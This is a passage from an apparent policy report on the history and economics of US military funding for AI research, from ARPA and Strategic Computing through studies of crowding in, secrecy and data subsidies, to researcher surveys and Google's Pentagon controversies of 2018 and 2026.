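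The informality had drawbacks, and it put public money at risk rather than the money of a private investor's clients. Licklider worked on the Project MAC proposal with a former MIT colleague, apparently reviewed it alone, and later returned to MIT to direct the project. Roland and Shiman found few accusations of favouritism, even from researchers outside ARPA's circle, but they take seriously the complaint that concentrating money in a few rich centres could deprive others of funding and exclude unfashionable ideas.

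Results were shared more openly than is usual at frontier AI companies today. IPTO held yearly meetings where its researchers presented and debated their work, and separate meetings for graduate students. ARPA's way of funding did little to help those students continue the same research at other universities after they graduated. Many instead took their methods into civilian work, which spread the methods faster.

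### The Mansfield Amendment and the cuts of the 1970s

Military research funding became more restrictive during the Vietnam War. In November 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which limited the DoD to funding research of "direct and apparent" use to a specific military function. Senator Mike Mansfield wanted civilian agencies such as the NSF to fund basic science. Congress repealed the amendment a year later, but the DoD kept the cautious funding practices it had adopted.

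Lawrence Roberts, who ran IPTO from 1969 to 1973, later recalled more paperwork and a larger share of development work, which was easier to defend. He also said that AI submissions to Congress emphasised possible impact and left out theory. Some of the change was therefore in how officials described the research. The National Research Council found that funding for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford barely fell, although researchers had to write more reports and show more tangible results.

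Roberts's biggest new AI project was Speech Understanding Research, which began in 1971 with $3 million a year for five years. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences had advised against it. Roberts wanted a system that could understand a vocabulary of 10,000 words spoken by anyone. His advisers, including Newell and Licklider, recommended a vocabulary of 1,000 words on a restricted subject, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people.

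Five years later a Carnegie Mellon system called HARPY came closest to the goal and may have exceeded it, but nobody had agreed at the start exactly how to test the systems. DARPA's managers disagreed about the result, and the agency dropped the five-year follow-up Roberts had planned. Roland and Shiman write that speech research lost its funding because it missed its benchmarks. Licklider thought the research had met its main objectives but had produced no device impressive enough to save it.

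Five years was too short to judge this project. Two Carnegie Mellon students who worked on it, James and Janet Baker, had tried a purely statistical method that was out of fashion among AI researchers. They took the method to IBM, founded Dragon Systems in 1982 and won a DARPA contract in 1986. Their company released a successful dictation program in 1997, 26 years after the project began. Both companies and the military funded work on the method in the intervening years.

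George Heilmeier, an electrical engineer who directed DARPA from 1975 to 1977, cut the agency's funding for speech research. Before signing anything, he demanded answers to a fixed set of questions, including what was new about an idea, how to measure success and what the "mid-term exams" would be. By his account, a group of AI researchers told him that his job was to get money to good people and ask no questions. He replied that this was irresponsible, and complained that they wanted "a cashier's booth set up in the Pentagon".

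IPTO put about 60% of its money into basic research in the early 1970s, but only 42% in fiscal 1980. Adjusted for inflation, DARPA's funding fell steadily from 1970 to 1976 and had not recovered by 1979. Heilmeier did support AI that the services could use, such as a simulated Navy command centre. Roland and Shiman judge that he forced some useful reforms on the field, though researchers hated them.

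Civilian institutions also lost patience with AI, so the military was not entirely to blame for the 1970s cuts. IBM had done so by 1960, and in 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a very sceptical survey of AI for a British civilian research council. The DoD then set up its own panel, and DARPA moved money out of robotics, hurting the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), which had built a mobile robot called Shakey. Historians disagree about how much Lighthill affected American funding.

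### Strategic Computing, 1983 to 1993

Robert Kahn became head of IPTO in 1979 on condition that its budget would grow. He had helped design the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, and believed that several branches of computing were close to major advances. His plan resembled a pyramid, with better chip-making tools at the bottom, then faster chips, new kinds of computer and AI software, and machine intelligence at the top. DARPA would advance all the layers together, so that each could support the one above it.

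Kahn thought research too uncertain to promise particular products, but DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, understood that Washington would want some. According to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, Cooper won support for the programme partly because he was willing to name military applications. He also linked it to President Reagan's defence build-up and to fear of Japan, whose government was funding its own "Fifth Generation" computers.

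DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), the plan for the programme, appeared that October, and the agency cleared it for unlimited public release. The plan had one application for each of the main services:

- The Army would get an autonomous land vehicle, which could scout or even fight without a crew.
- The Air Force would get a pilot's associate, a computerised co-pilot to help with electronic weapons and dogfights.
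- The Navy would get a battle management system to help commanders at sea.

To support them, DARPA wanted computers that could carry out ten billion instructions a second and see, hear, speak and reason somewhat like a person. *Failsafe Computing*, a critical article from the period, put the cost at $600 million over five years, beginning with $50 million in 1984. Over the full decade, DARPA spent about $1 billion more on computing than it otherwise would have.

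The programme changed who received the money and what they did with it. About 60% was for industry, and more than 20 of the 30 main contractors for software and AI were established defence firms. The National Research Council gives these figures for all federal spending on AI research:

| Federal AI research | 1984 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic research | $44.1 million | $86 million |
| Applied research | $61.5 million | $188 million |
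| Total | $105.6 million | $274 million |
| DoD share of basic research | 73% | 59% |
| DoD share of applied research | 92% | 95% |

Funding for basic research nearly doubled, so applied work did not simply grow at its expense. But civilian agencies supplied much of that increase, while the DoD put most of its new money into applied work. The programme accounts for about $435 million of these totals from 1984 to 1988, well short of the planned $600 million. Some of the difference may be spending on chips and other hardware, which the AI totals leave out.

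Contractors had trouble meeting the best-known milestones because the AI either didn't work well enough or worked alone but not as part of a larger system. In 1987 the land vehicle drove itself a few hundred metres over rough ground at about 3 km/h, which was impressive then but of little military use. Companies had meanwhile been selling expensive computers for running LISP, McCarthy's programming language for AI, but cheaper general-purpose workstations soon destroyed that market.

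DARPA shifted its attention to what it called high-performance computing. The new "grand challenges" were problems such as modelling the weather, which needed very fast computers but not intelligent ones. Roland and Shiman conclude that the parts never connected in the way Kahn had hoped and that DARPA never achieved machine intelligence, though some of the separate technologies were remarkable. In *ARPA and SCI*, the reviewer Gwern thinks many of the goals were premature.

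In *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, another reviewer, Bowen, points out that Tim Berners-Lee invented the World Wide Web in the same years with almost no money, and wonders what DARPA might have achieved by backing networks instead of AI. DARPA had backed networks earlier. The web runs on internet protocols that Kahn and Vinton Cerf designed, and Kahn did much of his work on networking at DARPA.

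A better case for the AI spending is DART, a planning system that the armed forces used to move troops and supplies in the Gulf War of 1990–91. A former head of DARPA reportedly said that DART alone justified everything the agency had ever spent on AI. He had an obvious interest in making such a large claim, and he was speaking of military value, which the National Research Council did not try to assess.

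DARPA's treatment of its own historians is also evidence about oversight. The agency commissioned the study by Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, then spent months arguing with their university over whether the contract required their best efforts or a manuscript DARPA found acceptable. A later contract required the buyer's approval before publication. A new office director cancelled the funding on the grounds that a favourable history would look like a whitewash and an unfavourable one would help the agency's enemies. Roland finished the book without DARPA's support. He and Shiman never got full access to the agency's files, and found better documents in the garages and attics of former staff.

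### Computer scientists against the programme

Strategic Computing had organised critics from the start. In 1981 researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center began an internal mailing list about nuclear war, which grew into Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR). One of CPSR's founders, Severo Ornstein, had worked on an air-defence network and helped to write his company's winning bid to build the ARPANET.

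Members argued that the DoD should not build large military systems because their software would contain errors that nobody could find in advance. Finn and DuPont (2020), in *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism*, report that the group applied this argument both to Strategic Computing and to Reagan's proposed missile shield, the Strategic Defense Initiative. A missile shield can't be fully tested before it is needed, whereas a robot vehicle can be tested many times, though not in every situation it might meet in a war.

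Some members also objected on moral grounds because they did not want the military to decide what their profession was for. They argued over whether to say so in public or to stick to technical points, on which they could speak as experts. Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman published an assessment of DARPA's plan, and *Computers and People* (1985) printed the assessment for a wider readership. Jon Jacky wrote for the group's newsletter and for *The Atlantic*, and later collected his articles as *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*.

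The critics could read DARPA's plan because it had been published, and many early members of their group worked at a private Xerox laboratory that did not need DARPA's money. They would have had neither advantage if the work had been secret. Finn and DuPont found that Xerox's managers neither supported the activism nor made threats against it. Elsewhere, some members lost opportunities because the military dominated computer science. The DoD still went ahead with Strategic Computing, and the programme later changed direction more because of disappointing results than because of protest.

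### Did military money change the science?

Historians of physics have argued for decades about a broader version of CPSR's concern. In *Behind Quantum Electronics* (1987), Paul Forman argued that military money after 1940 drew American physicists towards techniques and devices that the armed forces wanted, and away from a deeper understanding of nature. He thought the physicists believed they were choosing their own problems, but the money had already changed which problems seemed worth choosing. Daniel Kevles replied in *Cold War and Hot Physics* (1990) that nobody can say what physics would have become without the Cold War. He saw physicists as active partners who advised the government and used its money to expand many kinds of research, including very abstract work.

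AI's early years fit Kevles's account fairly well. The field had a research programme before ARPA existed, and a private foundation had paid for its founding workshop. Newell said that his work with Simon followed their business school's agenda, even while the Air Force and ONR were paying for it. Licklider justified Project MAC to the military as command and control research, but his own aim was to change how people used computers in general. Roberts's submissions to Congress suggest that skill in presenting broader research in military terms lasted into the 1970s.

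Forman's argument is stronger when comparing fields of research rather than individual projects. ARPA favoured large teams building whole systems over single scholars, and it concentrated its funding on very few universities. SRI's robotics centre set out to build machines that could gather information "in a hostile environment", a military requirement that led to basic research on planning and vision. That work lost support when DARPA's priorities changed, despite its achievements. Later, DARPA held yearly speech recognition contests with agreed tests. Good methods spread quickly, but critics thought everyone had begun to work on the same few approaches.

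In *The Closed World* (1996), Paul Edwards extended the argument to computing and AI. He used "closed world" to describe a way of thinking in which computers turn everything, including war and the human mind, into a system that people can model and control. He thought scientists and officers shaped each other's goals, rather than generals dictating the research. Finn and DuPont describe Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) as an attempt to resist closed-world thinking by pointing to the bugs and confusion of real systems.

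Whirlwind, an early computer at MIT, began in 1944 as part of a Navy flight simulator. Its designer, Jay Forrester, turned it into a general-purpose machine fast enough to respond to events as they happened, and his estimate of the cost rose from $875,000 for the whole project to almost $3 million. When the Office of Naval Research planned to cut its funding, air defence gave the machine a new purpose and a new source of funding. Forrester had his own agenda throughout, but Whirlwind survived because he found a military problem that it could solve.

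On this evidence, military funders gave individual AI researchers a great deal of freedom before 1969 but still determined which kinds of AI could grow. One country's history cannot prove that the funding itself caused these outcomes. It does not show how AI would have developed in the United States if companies or civilian agencies had paid for it on the same scale, and the Cold War was affecting universities, industry and public opinion at the same time. The success of generous grants in the 1960s also does not mean that similar grants would suit frontier AI, where a single training run may cost more than Licklider's office spent in its whole history.

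### Later DARPA programmes and the rise of company money

DARPA returned to self-driving vehicles in 2004, this time offering a prize instead of a contract. No vehicle finished the first Grand Challenge, a race across the Mojave Desert. Five finished in 2005, and a Stanford team won the $2 million prize. DARPA held a third contest on mock city streets in 2007. Google hired several of the leading competitors for its driverless car project, so the military contests helped train staff for a commercial programme.

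CALO was a more traditional DARPA-funded project, led by SRI from 2003, to build an office assistant that learned from its user. Apple's Siri was a spin-off from CALO, as DatacenterDynamics' *Understanding United States national AI strategy* notes. In each case, DARPA paid for the risky early stage and a company later paid to make a product.

Companies overtook the government as funders of computing research long before they did so in AI. Roland and Shiman report that federal agencies paid for about two-thirds of American computing research in the 1950s, half in 1965, a quarter in the mid-1970s and 15% by 1979. By the early 21st century, industry was spending more than the government on research across all fields, according to *Federal Funding for Academic Research*, though the federal government still supplied most of the research money at universities.

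AI followed later because for decades few companies could earn much from it. That changed after 2012, when three researchers at the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest with a neural network, a program that learns from examples, running on two video-game graphics chips. Google hired all three within months and bought the British laboratory DeepMind in 2014. Companies like Google could recover their costs by using the new methods in search, advertising and translation, and they owned the data and computers that the methods required.

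In 2018 DARPA announced AI Next, a campaign to spend more than $2 billion over several years on AI that could explain its decisions and cope with unfamiliar situations. That sum would once have dominated the field, but the following year Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI alone. The DoD had also begun to buy commercial AI, most controversially for Project Maven, which analysed drone video. Google withdrew from the project after its staff protested.

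No one can say exactly when private spending on AI passed public spending. Federal agencies lack a standard, timely way to report their AI research spending, as the technology and national security think tank SCSP (2024) complains, and late budgets make the totals even harder to track. Companies rarely separate AI from the rest of their research spending.

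## Statistical studies of defence money and private innovation

A single country's history provides limited evidence, so economists compare many industries, companies or inventions that received different amounts of government money or different treatment. These comparisons can mislead because officials don't hand out money at random. If an agency picks the best companies, they may do well even if the money made no difference, while money given to struggling companies may look useless even when it helped.

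A fair comparison needs differences in government support that are unrelated to how promising each company is. Economists have used differences that arose from shifts in world politics, the cut-off line of a grant competition, the start and end of the Second World War, and the number of street cameras in Chinese cities.

### Public money and private research budgets

Extra public money can raise private research spending (crowding in) or displace it (crowding out). It might raise private spending if a company can use a government-funded laboratory for its own projects. It might displace private spending if it funds work a company would have done anyway, or if the government hires scientists whom companies wanted.

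In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2025) tested which effect is larger by examining how private research spending responded to earlier government funding. They used data on industries in the OECD countries, a group of mostly rich democracies, and on individual companies in France.

To isolate the effect of government funding, Moretti and his co-authors relied on changes in defence budgets. A country's total spending on defence research rises and falls with events such as the attacks of 11 September 2001, which had little to do with the prospects of, say, its chemical companies. When the total rises, an industry that usually gets a large share of it can expect a large increase, whatever its own prospects. The researchers used this predicted increase as an instrumental variable, meaning that they considered only the changes in government funding that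 it could explain.

They found that government funding crowded in private research, with 10% more government funding leading on average to 5% to 6% more privately funded research. Their 2019 draft put the increase at 4.3%, according to ITIF (2019), a Washington think tank on technology policy, so the estimate depends on choices about data and method. They also found that public funding in one country raised private research in the same industry abroad.

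These figures are elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one thing that results from a 1% change in another, so 5% more private research for 10% more public funding is an elasticity of 0.5. Suppose a government spends $1 billion on research in an industry and companies spend $3 billion of their own. If the government adds $100 million, or 10%, an elasticity of 0.5 means that companies add 5% of $3 billion, which is $150 million. Each extra public dollar brings in $1.50 of private money. In general, for small changes:

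*extra private dollars per extra public dollar = elasticity × (private spending ÷ public spending)*

ITIF used the lower figure from the draft to estimate that $70 billion of American defence research in 2004 led to about $71 billion of private research.

A defence build-up usually brings weapons orders as well as research contracts, and companies may expand their own research in the hope of winning those orders. Part of the estimated effect could therefore come from the prospect of sales rather than from research funding. An average across industries is also a poor guide to any one of them, especially one as unusual as frontier AI.

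### Why the elasticity does not carry over to frontier AI

The formula gives implausibly large results when private spending far exceeds public spending. The DoD has requested $2.2 billion for AI research. Suppose that a tenth of the four big technology companies' planned $725 billion, or $72.5 billion, is for frontier AI. With an elasticity of 0.5, a 10% increase in the DoD's research money, or $220 million, would lead the companies to spend another $3.6 billion, which is more than $16 for each additional public dollar. If all $725 billion were counted, the increase would be about $165 for each additional public dollar.

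Companies seem to have little reason to do this. They base their budgets on what they expect to earn and what their rivals are building, and $220 million from the DoD would hardly affect either.

Another method is to apply the dollar-for-dollar ratio from ITIF's example. The same $220 million would then bring in $220 million of private money, a rise of 0.3%, and the elasticity would be 0.03 instead of 0.5. The two methods give the same answer when private spending is about twice public spending, but for frontier AI they differ by a factor of 16, and the OECD data don't show which is closer to the truth. The elasticity of 0.5 comes from industries and periods in which the state paid for a substantial share of research, and it does not hold at every share.

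Government money could still crowd out private AI research if both need the same scarce resources. The DoD's proposed AI Arsenal would need chips and electricity that commercial developers also want. If chipmakers couldn't expand quickly, prices would rise, and companies might spend more while getting less computing power. An economist who looked only at spending would count this as crowding in, even though private research had shrunk.

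### Who chooses the topic

Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024), in *Opening up Military Innovation*, studied what happened when the US Air Force let companies choose which technologies to propose. The Air Force pays small companies for research through the federal Small Business Innovation Research programme. Its topics had been very narrow, such as a substitute for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. In 2018 it also began to run open competitions, in which a company could propose any technology it thought the Air Force might need.

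Government evaluators scored each proposal independently, and the highest-scoring companies won awards, as many as the budget allowed. A company just above the cutoff is hardly better than one just below it, so if the narrow winners later do much better than the narrow losers, the award is the likely reason. This method, called regression discontinuity, would fail if an evaluator could raise a favoured company's score above the cutoff, but no single evaluator controlled the result.

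The main sample has 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an award from the programme. Howell and her co-authors followed them until January 2023. The effects below are in percentage points.

| Later outcome | Share of all applicants | Effect of winning on a set topic | Effect of winning on an open topic | Difference (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoD contract outside the programme | 16.6% | −8.6 | +11.4 | 20.0 (9.6) |
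| Venture capital | 9.2% | −0.6 | +11.8 | 12.4 (6.0) |
| Any patent | 11.2% | −8.7 | +8.9 | 17.6 (6.9) |
| Patent of above-average originality | 3.6% | −1.4 | +7.0 | 8.4 (2.8) |
| At least two more awards from the programme | 3.1% | +9.3 | −0.7 | −10.0 (5.3) |

Winning an award on an open topic helped companies to attract investors, obtain patents and sell to the military. Winning one on a set topic had none of these effects, but it probably made further awards from the same programme more likely. Officials had complained for years about companies that relied on such awards and never sold anything else.

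The estimates are imprecise. A standard error measures how much an estimate could vary by chance, and the true value usually lies within about two standard errors of the estimate. The true difference for DoD contracts could be anywhere from 1 to 39 points. With all 21,365 proposals since 2003 included, the estimated difference fell to 9.4 points, with a standard error of 4.3.

Open topics may also have had better results because they attracted better companies. Their applicants were more likely to have venture capital already (9.7%, against 2.3% for set topics). On the most pessimistic assumptions, hidden differences between applicants could account for about half of the gap in contracts and venture capital. But among 507 companies that had earlier applied for a set topic, winning an open award still raised the chance of a DoD contract by about 15 percentage points. Set topics with looser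 wording also led to more patents than tightly worded ones.

The open awards were only about $50,000 each, a third as much as those on set topics. Howell and colleagues think the open awards worked by showing investors that a very large customer was interested. Anduril, a weapons company founded in 2017, won its first US government contract, an open award, in 2019. By the end of 2023 it had at least $756 million in contracts from the armed services. Anduril is exceptional and already had venture capital, but it shows how a small award can lead to large sales.

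The result is more relevant to small companies that adapt AI models for military use than to OpenAI and Anthropic, which don't need a $50,000 award to convince investors that they have customers. It also provides some support for giving researchers the kind of freedom ARPA allowed in the 1960s, although a start-up trying to sell a product is in a very different position from a university laboratory with a three-year contract.

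None of the programme's projects was classified. The researchers could also link a later DoD contract only to the company, not to the technology that won the award. A contract shows that the military bought something from the company, but not that the purchase worked.

### Wartime contracts

During the Second World War, the US government suddenly began funding applied research on a huge scale, so the period can be used to test the effects of such spending. Its Office of Scientific Research and Development, led by the engineer Vannevar Bush, paid universities and companies to work on radar, medicines and many other things. In *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) used data on all the inventions the office funded to compare places and technologies that received a lot of this work with those that received little, before and after the war.

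The office closed soon after the war, but its effects lasted at least until the 1970s. Places where it had funded more research became centres for the same technologies, with more patents, new high-tech companies and jobs. Gross and Sampat attribute this mainly to clustering, in which skilled people and specialised companies attract others to the same place. American invention as a whole also shifted permanently towards the fields the office had funded. This supports Paul Forman's view that military money changed which kinds of science grew, though it can't show whether the fields that lost out would have been more valuable.

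The comparison assumes that the places favoured with wartime contracts would otherwise have grown at the same pace as the rest. This may not be true, because officials in a hurry chose the most capable laboratories, some of which might have pulled ahead anyway. Many of these laboratories also received military money during the Cold War. If they got it because of their war work, that money was itself a result of the wartime contracts, but a few years of funding might not have been enough without the decades of funding that followed.

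Private investors paid for most of the existing centres of frontier AI, most notably around San Francisco. The DoD would have to spend far more than it does now to move these centres or to change what most of their researchers work on. It could have more effect on neglected subjects for which companies expect few customers, since a modest sum might be most of the funding for those subjects.

### The measured cost of secrecy

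Some military research has to be secret, but secrecy has drawbacks that don't appear in any budget. During the Second World War, the US patent office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 patent applications secret, which barred them from publishing the inventions or applying for patents abroad. The office lifted the orders all together when the war ended, and it can still issue new ones.

*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2023) used these secrecy orders to study how secrecy affects invention. A patent application from 1940 could stay secret for about five years, while one from 1945 might stay secret for only a few months. Because this difference depended largely on the date and not on the quality of the invention, Gross could test whether later inventors made less use of ideas that had been secret for longer. Citations in later patents give a rough count of that use.

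Longer secrecy reduced how often patents were cited. ITIF's *Secret Patents Filed in 1945 Were Cited 15 Percent More* (2019) takes its figure from an early draft and compares patents filed in 1945 with those filed in 1940. The figure's reliability depends on how well the comparison corrects for other changes over those five years, including changes in the technologies themselves.

Companies that received many secrecy orders also moved their patenting, and perhaps their research, into other fields. The effect lasted until at least 1960, about fifteen years after the orders had ended. Some companies stopped patenting for a time. In his summary of the research, Gross says that the shift was largest among companies that were outside the wartime research effort and had to accept the restrictions without getting research contracts in return.

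Patents may have fallen more than invention did, because a company that has had trouble with the patent office can keep inventing and not disclose the results. Gross also found that the secrecy orders seem to have had the benefit of keeping sensitive technology out of public view. They may not have kept it from a rival's spies, who took the design of the atomic bomb from a project far more secret than an ordinary patent application.

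Classifying the details of frontier AI models would withhold less from the public than the patent secrecy orders of 1942 did. A patent gives an inventor legal protection in exchange for publishing the invention, so those orders withheld inventions the public would otherwise have seen. AI companies already keep most details of their best models private. Classifying those details could still stop researchers from discussing them with colleagues who lack clearance.

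Lost sales would probably matter more. The wartime orders stopped companies from selling the covered inventions. A developer that pays for its research by selling access to its models could not survive for long if the government classified its main product. It could more easily accept secrecy for a separate military version, as long as the restrictions didn't spread to the underlying model.

### Government data as a subsidy

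Governments can also help AI companies by giving them data. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) studied Chinese facial-recognition companies. Training the software requires huge numbers of pictures of faces from different angles, which the police have. A company that wins a police contract can often use police video to improve its algorithms and may then use the data or the improved algorithms in products for shops.

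The researchers identified 7,837 of these companies and searched nearly three million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019. For 919 of the companies, the first government contract came from a police or other public security body. The researchers called a contract "data-rich" if the local area had more surveillance cameras per person than the median. They then counted each company's new software products before and after its first contract.

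Any police contract brings a company money, reputation and official connections. Comparing winners of data-rich contracts with winners of other police contracts removes much of the effect of these benefits and gives a closer estimate of the effect of the data alone. The researchers call the method triple differences because it compares periods, companies and types of contract.

Three years after a data-rich contract, a company had released about 1.9 more commercial products than it would have after an ordinary police contract. The standard error was 0.55, so the true number was probably between 0.8 and 2.9. The increase equals about 20% of what the companies had released before their contracts. They also released 2.9 more products for government. Police work probably took some engineers away from commercial software, but the gains from the data outweighed this crowding out.

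Companies with data-rich contracts were older and had more capital, but Beraja and colleagues found no difference in growth before the contracts. Faster earlier growth would have been a serious problem for the comparison. The result also held when they left out Beijing and Shanghai, where political connections might matter most.

Some of the measurements are rough. The researchers inferred access to data from the number of cameras rather than observing what each company received. The program that sorted products by type of customer was right only about 72% of the time. Counting releases also gives a minor tool the same weight as a best-selling product, although the result barely changed when the researchers counted only major releases.

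This is the only one of the five studies about AI companies, and it suggests that a government could influence them without spending much. But facial recognition is a special case because the state had by far the best data. Developers of language models began with text from the internet, which they could get without a police contract. Government data would matter more in fields such as health or nuclear physics, where the state holds records that no company can buy. Even there, a company could improve its commercial models only if the agreement let it reuse the data or whatever the model had learned from them. Classified data would be the hardest to reuse, because the model's output might reveal them to customers.

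Beraja and colleagues warn that giving data to a few companies could also discourage new ones from entering the market, a harm their study doesn't measure.

### Outcomes that the studies leave out

All five studies measure success by research spending, patents, contracts, investment, jobs or software releases. These are reasonable indicators of how much companies invent and whether anyone will pay for it, but they don't show whether a product is safe, who might misuse it, or whether anyone outside the company and the government can find these things out.

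Government contracts that count as a success in a study of innovation can also harm political freedom. In the Chinese study, an extra police surveillance program counts as one more innovation, however the police use it. In a 2021 draft, Beraja and colleagues noted that a surveillance state's demand for AI might help the economy grow while steering invention in a bad direction and infringing civil liberties. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues found that local unrest in China led officials to buy more facial-recognition AI, which then helped to suppress unrest.

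Safety work could look like failure in these statistics. A developer that spent six months testing a model before selling it would have fewer releases and later sales than a rival that skipped the tests. A count of patents or products also wouldn't show whether military money encouraged companies to take more care or less. Accountability is just as hard to measure. The Air Force study covers unclassified awards with public winners, so it leaves out the secret work that outsiders find hardest to check.

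The studies' data also predate today's AI industry. Howell and colleagues' article appeared in a journal in 2025, but the awards it covers and the Chinese contracts both ended in 2019, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

Repeating the tests on frontier developers would be difficult. The Air Force study had thousands of applicants, many of them close to the cutoff for winning. The DoD's awards of July 2025 went to only four companies, with no comparable group of companies that narrowly lost, and all four were already growing very fast on private money. Economists could learn more from the many smaller AI companies that apply for open awards, and could measure outcomes such as safety testing, reported incidents and publication as well as the usual patents and investment. They would need the scores of losing applicants, which the Air Force doesn't publish but did share with Howell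 and her co-authors, one of whom worked for the Air Force.

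## Surveys of researchers and studies of grant texts

Surveys can show whether AI researchers want military money, which economists' figures for patents and contracts don't. This matters because few people can build frontier AI, so a developer would have trouble replacing staff who refused to work for the DoD. Two research teams asked AI specialists about military work in 2019 and 2020, before ChatGPT was released and before the DoD hired the frontier companies. Opinion may have changed a good deal since.

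### What AI specialists said in 2019 and 2020

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, surveyed people with AI skills at companies in the United States for *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020). CSET found these people through LinkedIn in six metropolitan areas and emailed about 4,000 of them between March and May 2020. Only 160, or 4%, replied.

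The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) asked AI professionals how they felt about working on an AI project funded by a US Department of Defense (DoD) grant or contract. Of the 140 who answered, 38% felt positive, nearly 40% felt neutral and fewer than a quarter felt negative. The benefit they most often picked from a list was interesting problems, and the most common downside was discomfort with how the DoD might use the work. Some also disliked limits on publishing or feared losing control over a project's direction.

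Each respondent also read one of five descriptions of a DoD contract that their employer might bid for. The contracts were for predicting extreme weather to help disaster relief, giving soldiers augmented-reality headsets, or improving the DoD's office work. The weather and headset contracts each came in two versions, one purely American and one with allies. Of those who read about the purely American weather contract, 86% were willing to do the work, compared with 42% for the purely American headset contract.

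Only 19 people read that headset description, so 42% is eight people, and the true share could be from about 20% to 65%. The gap between disaster relief and combat is more reliable, because it was statistically significant when CSET compared average willingness. Working with allies made no clear difference.

Respondents resembled the wider group in location and size of employer, and leaving defence out of the invitation did not noticeably change the response rate. Even so, the 96% who did not reply may view the DoD more or less favourably than those who did.

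Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed a more academic and international group. They emailed 3,030 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 of them (17%) answered at least some questions in September and October 2019. Each respondent saw two of three military uses of AI and rated their support for other researchers in their country working on each, from −2 (strongly oppose) to +2 (strongly support). Those who opposed the work then chose what they would do if their own organisation took it up.

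| Military use | Average rating | Strongly opposed | Opponents who would do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets by themselves | −1.3 | 58% | under 1% |
| Surveillance tools for intelligence agencies | −0.3 | 20% | 4% |
| Logistics | +0.5 | 6% | 8% |

Of all respondents, 31% said they would resign or threaten to resign if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, and 25% said they would speak out in public. In CSET's experiment, resigning was one of the least popular responses. The difference may come from the questions, since a headset for soldiers is much less alarming than a weapon that picks its own targets. The samples also differed. About 63% of CSET's respondents worked for a company that had held a DoD contract since 2015, whereas academics risk little by saying they would resign over a weapons programme,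 because a university is unlikely to start one.

Zhang and her co-authors also asked whom researchers trusted to shape advanced AI in the public interest. Those working in the United States gave the US military an average of 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 3, less than half the 1.56 that the American public had given it a year earlier. Researchers trusted OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft more than they trusted militaries. Most (84%) also thought researchers must always share a general description of their methods, a view that would be hard to reconcile with classified work.

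A third survey, by RAND, covered 1,178 software engineers between December 2020 and April 2021. ExecutiveGov (2022) reports that at least a third of respondents from three large software companies felt uncomfortable with lethal uses of AI. CSET later compared RAND's results with its own and concluded that most people in both surveys were willing to work on DoD projects. Most of the opposition in these years was thus to particular uses of AI, especially lethal ones, rather than to DoD funding.

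### Project Maven and the protest that worked

Google employees had an early chance to act on such views over Project Maven, a DoD drone-video project that began in 2017. Google won an 18-month contract to work on it. In 2018 more than 3,000 employees signed a letter telling their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to keep the company out of "the business of war". Some staged a walkout and several resigned. Google announced that it would not renew the contract and would not support the use of AI in weapons.

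Zhang and colleagues found that 59% of other researchers supported the decision and 9% opposed it. But employee protest did not always stop a contract, even in 2018. Aiken and colleagues recount that some Microsoft employees asked their company that year to drop its bid for a large DoD cloud-computing contract. Microsoft went ahead and won the contract in October 2019.

Many AI workers would also have found it hard to object. Only 17% of CSET's respondents said they always knew who was funding their projects. Respondents were divided on whether their opinions affected their company's funding decisions, with 46% agreeing and 35% disagreeing.

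### The Google letter of April 2026

About 600 Google employees made another appeal on 27 April 2026, asking Pichai to refuse all classified work for the DoD. Many worked at DeepMind, according to *Google Workers Petition CEO Pichai To Refuse Classified AI Work With Pentagon*, a Washington Post article reprinted in News India Times. Financial Express' *‘We call on you, Sundar’* (2026) adds that the signers included more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents.

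The employees objected to lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, but they asked for a much broader ban because of secrecy. They wrote that on a classified network, harmful uses could occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them". A ban on certain uses would do little if Google's staff could not tell whether the DoD was respecting it.

The next day, news broke that Google had signed. Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon for defense works* relays a report by The Information, based on one unnamed source, that the deal would let the DoD use Google's models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. On 1 May the DoD named Google among eight companies with such agreements (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny*, 2026).

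The two protests came at different stages, which weakens the evidence that employees had lost the leverage they had in 2018. In 2018 Google was already doing the work, and employees could press their case before the contract came up for renewal. In 2026 they wrote when the talks were nearly over, and managers may already have made up their minds. About a fifth as many people signed the 2026 letter, but others may have agreed with it and been afraid to sign.

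Google would probably also have been harder for its staff to sway in 2026, however strongly they objected. The Next Web points out that since Maven the company had removed the language on weapons from its AI principles, won a share of a $9 billion DoD cloud contract and supplied its Gemini model to three million Pentagon personnel. It therefore had more defence business to lose. OpenAI and xAI had already agreed to classified work, so a refusal by Google would not have kept such AI from the military. And in February the DoD had cut off Anthropic for insisting on limits, which showed Google what could happen if it refused.

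The work had also changed. Maven needed engineers to develop software for a particular military task, and they could delay it by refusing. Google described the 2026 agreement as access to its commercial models. An engineer who improves Gemini for ordinary customers probably improves it for the DoD too, so refusing to join a military project achieves much less. Google's staff might still have some leverage, because the agreement reportedly requires the company to help adjust the models' safety settings when the government asks.

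### Intentions and resignations

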